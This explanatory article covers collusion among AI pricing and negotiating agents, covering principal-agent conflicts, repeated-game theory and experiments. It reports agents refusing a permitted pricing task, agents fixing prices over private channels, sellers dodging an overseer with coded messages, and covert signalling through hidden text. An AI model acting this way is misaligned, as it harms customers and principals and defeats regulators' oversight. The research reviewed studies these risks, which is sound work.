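# Collusion between AI agents that negotiate or trade for different principals

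## Who the agents work for, who pays them, and what counts as collusion

Collusion between AI agents is cooperation between software systems acting for different people or firms that harms customers or the people the systems represent. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal with little supervision, doing things such as searching for offers, setting prices, bidding, and accepting or rejecting deals. Many recent agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, while older pricing programs use simpler learning rules. Economists already study two related problems. In research on cartels, they examine how sellers who ought to compete keep prices up together. In principal–agent theory, they examine brokers, managers and other intermediaries whose interests differ from those of the people who hired them. An AI agent that trades for someone can raise both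 problems in the same transaction.

### Principals, agents and operators

The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf an agent negotiates or trades. The operator is the company that runs the agent and earns money from the principal, the other side of the deal or the marketplace. In the simplest kind of delegation, one person gives the instructions, pays for the work and benefits from it. With AI agents, these roles can fall to different parties. Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a hotel room, and a booking site pays the agent's operator for each reservation. The hotel at the top of the list gets the booking, although the traveller would have preferred a cheaper one nearby. The traveller gave the instructions, the booking site paid and the hotel benefited, but only the traveller is the principal.

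Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, separated who the agent worked for from who paid for it. The shopper typed a request into ChatGPT, and the merchant paid OpenAI a fee. AI Central's newsletter article *The New Middlemen* put the fee at 4% of the sale. OpenAI said the fee did not affect product results (Fortune, 2025). But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. A merchant could therefore gain from joining even if the fee did not affect the ranking. OpenAI has since moved away from Instant Checkout. According to Anews' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026), the company will at first take no share of purchases made through its newer payment feature, though the feature could become a source of revenue later. The operator's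 incentives differ between the two arrangements, even if the shopper gives the same instructions.

*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for providers, advertisers and others whose aims shape an agent's behaviour without the user's knowledge. An agent influenced in this way is a "double agent" that nominally serves the user but secretly gives weight to someone else's aims. Stocker and Lehr expect the least technically skilled users to be most exposed, because they rely on ready-made products and can do little more than reword their instructions. They also warn that disclosure solves only part of the problem, since a user may know whose interests an agent serves and still be unable to change the agent.

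A gap between an agent's incentives and its principal's can sometimes benefit the principal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 observation that a person can gain by having someone with different incentives bargain for them, typically someone less desperate to reach agreement. A buyer who badly wants a flat may do better with an agent that is indifferent to it. The gap should therefore be judged by its effect on the principal's result.

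### A sale with $40 to divide

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60 for a used bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $100. These limits are their reservation prices. The $40 difference is the surplus, which the two sides divide by agreeing on a price. At $80 each gains $20, or half the surplus, so each has a relative share of 50%. At $90 the seller gains $30 and the buyer $10, so their relative shares are 75% and 25%. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller's relative share is (*p* − 60)/40. Any price strictly between $60 and $100 leaves both people better off than no sale.

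Each principal normally knows only their own limit. A buyer whose limit is $100 knows that she gains $10 by paying $90. She doesn't know whether the seller would have accepted $60 or nothing below $88, so she can't tell from the price alone whether her agent did well.

### Collusion between rivals

In collusion between rivals, agents on the same side of a market, such as competing sellers, coordinate at the expense of customers. The bicycle has only one seller, so this kind of collusion needs a different example.

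Two shops sell the same phone case, which costs either shop $10. There are forty possible customers. The first would pay up to $49.50, the next $48.50, and so on down to $10.50, so 50 − *p* customers buy at a whole-dollar price of *p*. If one shop charges $30, the other can charge $29 and take every customer, and the same incentive to undercut exists at any price noticeably above cost. When the shops compete only once and each maximises its own profit, the price falls to $10 or a cent above it, which is the competitive price. A single owner of both shops would instead maximise (*p* − 10)(50 − *p*) by charging $30, the monopoly price, at which twenty customers buy and the profit is $400.

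If two separate shops both keep their price at $30, each earns $200. Either could earn $399 for a while by charging $29, so high prices tend to collapse unless something sustains them. The customers as a group are $600 worse off at $30 than at $10. The shops get $400 of that, and nobody gets the other $200, because twenty people who value the case at more than it costs the shops go without one.

Any price above $10 in this market is supracompetitive, whatever its cause. Most real rivals sell slightly different goods, so even the competitive price is above cost. The right benchmark is therefore the one-time equilibrium price rather than the cost of production.

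The shops can arrive at $30 in two ways. In explicit collusion, they agree on the price. In tacit collusion, they exchange no messages and make no agreement, but each shop stops cutting its price because it finds that its rivals cut theirs in response. *Agentic AI*, a note by competition lawyers (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2025 experiment in which AI agents behaved this way in a repeated pricing game, answering a rival's cut with steep cuts of their own and then returning to high prices. The lawyers add that purely parallel conduct is not in itself unlawful, so whether the shops made an agreement can affect whether they broke the law.

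Rival agents running on language models have colluded in simulated markets. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes an explicit case that the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026. In the company's Vending-Bench evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked." In the simulations of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers running on a small DeepSeek model reached sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average, but five sellers did not reach it within 1,000 rounds.

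Researchers do not agree on a definition of collusion, and some proposed definitions would exclude tacit collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) starts from the idea of a coordinated deviation from rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense, but two shops that merely react to each other's prices may break no rule. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the word usually implies secrecy, and that intent is hard to ascribe to a simple trading algorithm. Given the difficulty with intent, it makes more sense to define collusion by what the agents do and who loses from it than by what they meant.

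One definition in the literature requires the colluding agents to gain jointly at a victim's expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) argues that software may not be better or worse off in any clear sense, and proposes looking at the harm instead. This objection is weaker for trading agents, because their principals and operators gain or lose money. The paper also says that agents must communicate to collude, although the communication can be implicit. By that standard, one agent's price cut in response to another's might count as communication.

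The line between tacit and explicit collusion can also blur because agents may communicate in ways people do not notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists covert signalling as a separate category, alongside explicit and tacit collusion. Prompers and colleagues describe how competitors might signal covertly by hiding text in material they publish regularly, so that one another's agents read it and raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. Such a scheme is explicit collusion if the competitors have agreed on it, however well they hide the messages.

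### Collusion against principals

In collusion against principals, agents on opposite sides of a deal coordinate at the expense of one or both of the people they represent. Suppose two loyal agents would have settled on $80 for the bicycle. The seller's operator offers the buyer's operator $5 for every sale above $95, and the agents settle on $96. The buyer pays $16 more, and the seller's side gives $5 of that to the operator who was supposed to protect her. Both principals can also lose. If the agents add a $10 service charge that goes to their operators, the buyer and the seller have $30 to divide instead of $40. They may not notice, because each still does better than with no sale.

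*Colosseum* (2026) formally models a similar problem in teams of agents. The team has an assigned joint objective, and collusion occurs when a coalition of two or more agents steers the system toward a different, hidden one. The damage is measured as regret, the shortfall against the best result under the assigned objective. A sale has no joint objective, since the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, but a similar comparison can be made for each principal separately, between what the principal got and what a loyal agent would have got in the same position. The second amount has to be estimated, and much of the difficulty in this field lies in estimating it.

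Evidence of collusion is also harder to find between these agents than between rival shops, whose prices anyone can look up. An abstract on the payments news site PYMNTS raises the possibility that agents bargaining with one another for their principals could reach cartel-like outcomes through private, unrecorded exchanges that people might not be able to read. The abstract reports no such case.

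### Coordination, compromise and incompetence

Coordination between agents is collusion only if it harms someone, and much of it doesn't. For example, a hotel's agent and a traveller's agent have to agree on a date format, a currency and a check-in time, and both principals want them to succeed.

A concession is not evidence of disloyalty either. A buyer's agent that opens at $65 and settles at $80 has conceded $15, but its principal still gains $20. An agent that pays $90 may also have bargained loyally if the seller had another bidder. A compromise serves both principals if each prefers it to their best alternative, although one may get a much larger share of the gain.

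Incompetence is the hardest of these to separate from collusion, because the outcome can be identical. A buyer's agent may accidentally reveal that its limit is $100 and then pay $98. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes several causes of bad deals that don't require the agents to work together: two agents use the same word for different things, an agent misreads what its principal meant, or a model trained to serve one user at a time fails to keep one party's information from another.

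A price of $98 could therefore result from a tough seller, a careless buyer's agent or a corrupt arrangement between operators. Comparing the agent's results across deals helps distinguish these explanations, because a careless agent should do badly against most opponents, while a colluding one should do badly mainly against its partner. Another test is to change how the operator earns its money, keep the model and instructions fixed, and see whether the price changes. A change would show only that the fee affects the agent's conduct, since collusion also requires some coordination with the other side.

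### Where agents already shop, negotiate and set prices

Consumer shopping agents were still at an early stage in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a service for US Pro subscribers, with a security check on every purchase. MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* reports that only a limited group of those subscribers had access at first. On 4 November, Google began gradually launching purchases inside its AI search mode and Gemini app in Canada. Walmart announced account profiles for agents in October. Customers approve each purchase by default, but can let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50 or $200. Bell's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse can phone businesses to book appointments and make reservations for paying subscribers. Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop.

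Purchases that agents complete from start to finish are a small part of US online retail. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that they will reach $1.44 billion in 2026, while Amazon's online stores took $68.5 billion in the third quarter alone. In a survey that Digiday also cites, 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent buy something without reviewing it first, and Fortune (2026) reported that Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first. The new payment services are designed for agents to choose a product and pay for it at a shop's checkout. An operator could steer that choice, but there is little haggling, so two agents have little opportunity to divide a surplus.

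Automated negotiation is further along in business purchasing. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). The vendor Pactum (2026) claims in a press release that more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises rely on its agents. Project44, a logistics company, scheduled the release of an agent for freight contracts for March 2026. Customers can let it negotiate renewals within approved limits or have it only make recommendations, according to FreightWaves' *Project44 launches AI agent to automate freight procurement*. In an interview covered by 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, the head of the procurement start-up Lio said that no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator, and that people approve each round at first, often on orders of $10,000 or $20,000, and give the agent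 more authority as they come to trust it. These accounts concern the buyer's agent, however, and the supplier's negotiator may well be a person.

Negotiations with AI agents on both sides still happen mostly in experiments and demonstrations. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, every participant had an agent, and the agents traded real belongings with one another. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), from the IT company Cognizant, describes systems able to complete such transactions as not yet practical, mainly because people do not trust agents to negotiate binding prices. In Cognizant's prototype, fixed code sets the price instead of the language models. The code receives the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum and, if the minimum is no higher than the maximum, sets a price halfway between them. If the catalogue price is below the buyer's maximum,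 the code uses the catalogue price in place of that maximum. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) extends this approach to a consumer's agent and a hotel's agent, in a demonstration with an invented hotel.

Setting prices by algorithm is the oldest of these uses. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017, well before there were agents built on language models. There is less public evidence about the newer agents. In April 2026, Prompers and colleagues illustrated the danger with the pricing experiment and a thread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which agents argued for forming cartels.

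## How pricing agents keep prices high without an agreement

If the two phone-case shops both charge $30, either can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Economists explain how a price like $30 can last by treating the market as a repeated game, in which the same sellers compete repeatedly and can respond to each other's past actions. A shop then has to weigh the extra profit from a price cut against the profit it will lose if its rival responds.

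### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose both shops follow the same rule: charge $30 as long as nobody has charged less, and charge $10 forever after any cut. A shop that cuts to $29 earns $399 once and nothing afterwards, while a shop that stays at $30 earns $200 in every period. The better choice depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of a dollar of profit earned one period later. It is lower if the owner is impatient or the market may soon close. At *δ* = 0.9, earning $200 in every period is worth $200 + $180 + $162 + …, or $2,000, which is more than the $399 from cutting.

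The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let *n* equal sellers of one good share the monopoly profit *M*. Each earns *M*/*n* per period, and that stream is worth *M*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)). By shaving its price slightly, a seller can take almost the whole of *M* once. It has no reason to do so if

*M*/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) ≥ *M*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To sustain high prices, the discount factor must be at least 0.5 with two sellers and 0.875 with eight. Extra sellers raise this threshold because each seller has a smaller share to lose, while the reward for undercutting stays the same.

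The punishment can be temporary. At *δ* = 0.9, two periods of pricing at cost are enough to deter one of two shops, though deterring one of eight takes fifteen. The threat is also credible, because a shop can't gain by charging more than $10 while its rival charges $10.

Software that changes prices often meets this condition easily. A shop that discounts the future at 10% a year and reprices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997, high enough to meet the condition in a market of more than 3,000 sellers. The harder requirements are that sellers notice one another's price cuts and expect a response. The condition also doesn't predict which price sellers will reach, since patient sellers could sustain $30, $20 or $10. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that repeated-game theory in general shows which outcomes are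 possible, but not which one a particular learning process will select. Researchers have therefore used simulated markets to find out which outcomes occur.

### Q-learning programs

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs could learn, by trial and error, to charge high prices and punish price cuts. The programs used Q-learning, a method much older than today's language models. A Q-learning program keeps a table that scores each price it could charge next, for every combination of last period's prices. The score estimates current profit plus discounted future profit. The program tries many prices at random, updates the scores with the profits it earns, and gradually settles on the prices that score best.

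Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. The programs punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. The researchers found the same pattern when they gave the sellers different costs or demand, changed the number of sellers and added uncertainty.

It was less clear that firms would use such programs. Q-learners typically need millions of periods of play, and a shop that changed its price once a day would take more than 2,700 years to get through one million. Competitors can also exploit them easily. The high prices depend on how much the programs experiment and on whether both sellers use the same algorithm, and many other learning algorithms don't produce them. Bichler and colleagues paired seven other algorithms in every combination, in a market for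 identical goods. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended at competitive prices.

### Language models in the same market

Language models avoid the long training period, because their developers have already trained them on large amounts of text. Some firms have begun to use generative AI for pricing, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested how language models set prices in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The paper's August 2026 version adds a test of a newer model.

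Fish and colleagues first tested which of five models could set a sensible price without a competitor. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ended two of its three runs by refusing to do the task. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, so they used it for the main experiment.

The market has two sellers whose products differ slightly, so a seller that undercuts wins some of its rival's customers rather than all of them. At prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first seller sells

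*q*₁ = 100 · exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, each of which costs 1 to supply. The 1 at the end of the formula represents customers who buy from neither seller. The competitive price is 1.47, at which each seller earns 22.3 per period, and the monopoly price is 1.92, at which each earns 33.8. If both charge 1.92 and one cuts its price by 10%, the cutter earns about 40 and its rival about 24. The threat of a permanent return to 1.47 would deter every such cut if the discount factor were at least about 0.39.

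Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each seller's agent read both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself, and then chose a price. The agents could not send each other messages. Their instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was software.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, called here the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt. Both told the agent that its top priority was the user's long-run profit and that it should explore different strategies. The profit prompt added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability", while the undercutting prompt added that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales volume. The undercutting prompt's addition gave GPT-4 no new information, since under either prompt it answered yes all twenty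 times when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more.

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profit prompt, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. But when an agent with the profit prompt faced one with the undercutting prompt, it charged more and earned less than its rival. A single seller can do better by choosing the undercutting prompt, even though the profit prompt is better for the sellers as a group.

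High prices also survived random changes in demand and a difference in product quality. In 12 further runs, Fish and colleagues modified the undercutting prompt to say that profit now is always preferable to profit later. In theory, impatience makes high prices harder to sustain, but the average price barely moved, at 1.685. This is only weak evidence that the agents ignore the future, because the instruction fits any discount factor below 1 and two sellers don't need to be very patient to keep prices high.

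Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment in February 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. Across 21 runs the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, still well above the competitive level. They found a similar effect in auctions where two bidders valued an item equally and competition should have pushed bids up to that value. Agents told that lower winning bids bring more profit often bid far below that value, and each earned an average of 11.5% of it, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often.

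To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the plans the GPT-4 agents wrote for themselves. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of these came from agents with the profit prompt. They then rewound the simulations to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it set a price again. The agents charged 0.039 more on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by a similar amount. The agents' plans therefore had a small effect on their prices.

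Fish and colleagues also looked for retaliation in the prices themselves. With the profit prompt, a price cut of 1 by one seller was associated with a cut of about 0.10 by the other in the next period, controlling for the second seller's own previous price. With the undercutting prompt, the associated cut was only 0.02. They interpret this as consistent with sellers rewarding high prices and punishing low ones.

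### What the agent sees

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its prompt. Bichler and colleagues kept the model fixed, mostly using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and varied the other deployment settings. Two sellers offered identical goods that cost 0.10 to supply, and customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was no more than 0.36. Some agents could choose only from 21 evenly spaced prices, which slightly widens the range of prices that count as competitive. If both sellers charge 0.126, two steps above cost, each gets half the customers. Undercutting by one step would win all the customers but halve the margin, leaving profit unchanged. With two sellers, any price from cost up to 0.126 is therefore competitive.

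In one setup, modelled on Fish and colleagues' experiment, agents set a single price every period after reading the raw history of both sellers' prices. When they faced copies of themselves, these agents kept prices high, at an average of about 0.32, and customers received only 15% of the available surplus. In the other setup, each agent received a summary of how its own prices had performed, but not its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods it assigned probabilities to the 21 possible prices, and the program drew prices from that distribution until the next decision. Prices in these markets fell quickly to the competitive range, and customers received 95% of the surplus.

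The two setups differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed the settings one at a time in the market with slightly different products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level, but hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the price elevation. Doing both reduced it further. With the full set of changes, prices were 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Each variant had five runs, and results varied a lot between runs when the agent's information was changed, so the order of the effects is more reliable than their exact size.

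The agents' notes suggest why information matters. When agents saw raw histories and their rivals' prices, they discussed the opponent in 96% to 99% of their notes, for example by warning against a price war. When they saw summaries and rivals' prices were hidden, they did so in only 3% to 6% of notes and wrote mainly about which of their own prices had led to sales. These agents shifted towards lower prices after a high one failed to sell.

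Hiding rivals' prices does not necessarily help customers. In one run, an agent with a raw history faced an agent that worked from summaries but set its probabilities every period and could see its rival's price. After about 45 periods, both were charging near the 0.36 ceiling. Over the last 100 periods, the first agent always charged 0.36, while the second matched it two-thirds of the time and otherwise undercut it by one step. The second agent took 66% of the profit, and the first never retaliated. When Bichler and colleagues hid the rival's price from the second agent, the average price over the same periods was 0.26, still well above the competitive range. Each arrangement was run only once, so these results show only what can happen.

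### Testing for punishment

Agents can keep prices high even if none of them would punish a cut. Two agents might both charge $30 because each has misjudged demand, and one that cut to $29 could then keep its gain. Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a running market, including the agents' histories and notes, and forcing one seller in the copy to lower its price for one period. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one to 1.63. If the other then charges 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has fully matched the cut.

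When a competitor cuts its price, a seller interested only in its current profit will usually lower its own price too, in this market by 29% to 44% of the competitor's cut. To identify punishment, Tran and Yu therefore looked for a larger response, and for evidence that the competitor did not gain from cutting its price.

Prices can move together simply because each seller is maximising its current profit, which weakens the statistical evidence for punishment in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Tran and Yu told gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, that only the current period mattered, which removed any reason to punish. Its prices still followed its rival's with a coefficient of 0.21, about twice what Fish and colleagues had found with the profit prompt.

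In the pricing game, Q-learners punished price cuts. When one seller was forced to cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much, and the first seller lost money. This supports Calvano and colleagues' interpretation of their results, which other researchers have disputed by attributing the high prices to quirks of the learning process. But Tran and Yu found such a quirk in a simulated financial market. Q-learning traders there held back their orders almost as much as a cartel would, but when one traded more aggressively, the others did not respond and it profited. The programs had stopped placing aggressive orders after random price movements made those orders seem less profitable than they were.

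Of nine language-model pricing agents given instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have matched only 37% of it. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit, 1.14 times the competitive level, was not significantly above that level. In Fish and colleagues' longer runs, the same model earned 1.22 times the competitive profit. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, the model used in Fish and colleagues' main experiment, so it is unclear whether those agents would have punished a cut.

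Most of the other agents seemed to be following crude pricing rules. Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which should make no difference to a strategic seller. In six of seven tests, prices moved relative to the competitive and monopoly levels. Some of these agents also wrote about price wars and retaliation but never retaliated. An agent can therefore keep its price high because it fears a price war that its rival would never start.

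Tran and Yu produced this situation by training a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents. When the opponent always copied the model's last price, the model learned not to undercut. Two copies of it then both charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit, but neither responded when the other cut its price by 10%, so a cut would have been profitable. When the training opponent often undercut the model, the model learned to match the cuts. Two copies of this version settled at almost the same price and profit as the first pair, but each fully matched a 10% cut, which made cutting unprofitable. An observer could not tell the two pairs apart from their prices alone. The version that matched cuts appeared in only four of nine training runs, and even then cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

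### High prices without threats

Prices can stay high even when one seller pays no attention to the other. Suppose two shops sell phone cases that cost them $10 each. One tosses a coin each day and charges $30 for heads and $16 for tails. The other runs a program that learns from experience which price earns the most. At $29, the program wins every customer on heads days and none on tails days, for an average profit of about $200 a day. To win every day it would have to charge $15, which earns only $175, so it settles on $29. The coin-tossing shop makes an average of $102 a day without threatening its rival. Customers pay $29 on half the days and $16 on the rest, both above cost.

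*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves a much more general version of this result. The proof uses a learning program with "no swap regret", which means that, in hindsight, it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one price with another. If both sellers use such programs, prices become competitive. But if one seller instead draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution that favours very high prices, the sellers can both end up near the monopoly price. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* explains that the two sellers' profits are then nearly equal, and neither would gain by switching to a different algorithm. Many different distributions have this effect, so a seller could choose one by accident.

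Sellers that ignore their rivals don't always end up with high prices, though. If two shops happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers, and a program that tracks only its own sales will underestimate how much customers care about price. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, prove that the programs correct this mistake if they keep experimenting enough, and prices then become competitive. If they reduce their experiments too quickly, prices can settle almost anywhere from near-competitive to near-collusive, depending on chance. Sellers that track their rivals' prices earn more than those that don't, so ignoring rivals is a poor way to collude.

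Information about rivals leads to competitive prices in Wu and Zeevi's model, but it helped keep prices high in Bichler and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because the sellers in the model use rivals' prices only to estimate demand and maximise current revenue. The language-model agents in the experiments also used those prices to predict how a rival would react, and sometimes decided against a profitable price cut because of that prediction.

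### Whether to call it collusion

Fish and colleagues use "collusion" broadly, for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to. Their definition covers both punishment and two programs that misjudge demand. Tran and Yu argue that collusion requires enforcement, meaning a response that makes undercutting unprofitable. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word because of its legal meaning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* suggests that economists may need to reconsider whether threats are necessary. The computer scientist Jason Hartline disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that collusion has to be "a two-way thing", in which either side could avoid colluding, and that a seller who draws prices at random against a learning program doesn't meet that standard.

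The broad definition is useful because customers pay the same high price whatever causes it. But the cause affects how easily the price can fall. If two agents charge $30 because neither has noticed that undercutting is profitable, one seller with better software can bring the price down. If instead they would respond to every cut with cuts of their own, that seller has a reason not to undercut. It therefore makes sense to reserve "tacit collusion" for high prices that depend on agents reacting to each other. The Q-learners in the pricing game meet that test. GPT-5.2 comes close, since it responds to cuts but rarely reaches a high price. The GPT-4 agents charged high prices and wrote about price wars, but nobody has shown that they would have fought one.

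## What agents do when they can send each other messages

Sellers that can only watch each other's prices have to guess what those prices mean. If one phone-case shop moves from $10 to $20, the other can't tell whether it is proposing $20, stopping on the way to $30 or making a mistake. Patient sellers could sustain any of these prices, so much of the difficulty is in settling on one, which they can do with a single message. Sellers can also use messages to divide up the customers, with one shop taking the north of the city and the other the south, and to warn each other what they will do to anyone who breaks the deal.

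Sending messages does not make undercutting less profitable. No court will enforce an agreement between the two shops to charge $30, so they have reason to keep to it only if they expect enough retaliation for undercutting. Agents that can talk might therefore reach high prices quickly and still fail to keep them.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. Three to eight agents took part, each with the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and said it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches." By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

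When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but sellers of the same good would also have matching prices if competition had driven them all down to cost. Anthropic did not publish the price levels or the number of runs. The game is good evidence that agents will use a private channel to fix prices, but it doesn't show how often they do so or how much customers lose.

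### A double auction with and without messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers that could message each other with sellers that couldn't. Five buyers and five sellers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded lots of an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. A lot cost each seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer, and no agent could trade more than one lot per round. In each round of this double auction, buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asks. The program then paired the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a pair traded at the price halfway between the two if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

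The researchers ran ten sessions in which each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and ten without messaging. They instructed each seller to secure the highest possible profit for its company and did not suggest any use for the messages.

The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. Agrawal and colleagues take $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value, as the competitive price. Sellers that could send messages consistently asked for more than $90, and their asks moved closer together over the session. Sellers that couldn't send messages stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the sellers' private reasoning without seeing their messages, and found more signs of coordination among those that could send them. Its scores barely changed when it rated the same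 500 rounds ten times, which shows that its ratings are consistent but not that they are accurate.

The effect on price is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from $88.06 to $92.87 with messages and from $86.18 to $89.69 without. By a rough calculation from these intervals, the $2.81 difference between the averages falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

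The $90 benchmark is also partly a convention, because with five sellers offering one lot each and five buyers wanting one each, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. A seller that lowers its ask can't sell a second lot in the same round, so it has much less reason to undercut than a phone-case shop does. An average price slightly above $90 could come from a cartel or from five sellers that each bargained stubbornly.

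Sellers that could talk also earned less on average, with a combined profit of $450.60 per session compared with $612.82 for sellers that couldn't. The intervals around these averages are also wide, from $381 to $521 with messages and from $385 to $919 without, so talking may not have reduced the sellers' profit. But the averages suggest that sellers didn't benefit from higher prices because they made fewer trades. Dividing the profits by the average margins gives very roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. If that is right, the buyers lost more from trades that never happened than from the higher price.

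Agrawal and colleagues also varied the model behind the sellers. The average price was $91.44 when all the sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and $88.63 when they all ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lowered its asks more readily to get a sale. Groups of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers averaged $89.37. The intervals around the three averages all overlap.

### Pressure from the boss and warnings from the regulator

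Agrawal and colleagues next added a message from the company's chief executive to the sellers' instructions. In it, the executive told each agent that management was tracking the average price of its completed trades, and that the agent would be "decommissioned" if it didn't maintain healthy margins. The average trade price rose to $96.26, with a narrow interval of $95.84 to $96.60, so there is little doubt that the pressure raised prices.

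It is harder to say how much of the increase came from collusion, because every seller under pressure also had the message channel. The experiment had no group with the pressure but without the channel, so it can't separate the two effects. An agent judged on the average price of its completed trades has a reason to hold out for a high price whatever the other sellers do, because a sale it fails to make doesn't lower its score. Still, the sellers did talk like members of a cartel. In the tenth round of one session, with no trades so far, a seller kept its ask at $96.77 and told the others that "seller unity" was their strongest tool.

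The sellers' combined profit averaged $377.81 under pressure, lower than the $450.60 they earned without it, although the interval runs from $200 to $593.

Oversight, by contrast, lowered prices. In these sessions, the sellers' instructions warned them that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the trading licence of any seller it caught colluding. An overseer agent read the messages each round and scored them from 1 to 4 for collusion. The sellers still colluded openly at first. Once the overseer gave a score of 4, the program limited all of them to messages of five characters or fewer for the rest of the session. Some kept trying to collude by sending "wait", a downward arrow or an emoji. Their asks became less uniform, and the average trade price was $86.24, slightly below the average for sellers that never had a channel.

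Because the warning came with a limit on messages, this experiment can't show whether the warning alone would have worked. The limit was probably responsible for much of the effect, since the sellers ignored the warning until the limit took effect. Even together, the warning and the limit failed when the sellers also had the chief executive's message, and the average price went back up to $96.16.

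### Taking turns to sell

Agents that can talk have also shared out sales by taking turns. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes eight-round auctions in which three buyers and three sellers could send each other private messages. The agents were told to maximise their total profit, and messaging was optional. In one game, GPT-4o proposed that it win one round by asking 70 while another seller asked 71, and that the other seller win the next. A rotation like this gives each seller some business without anyone having to cut prices.

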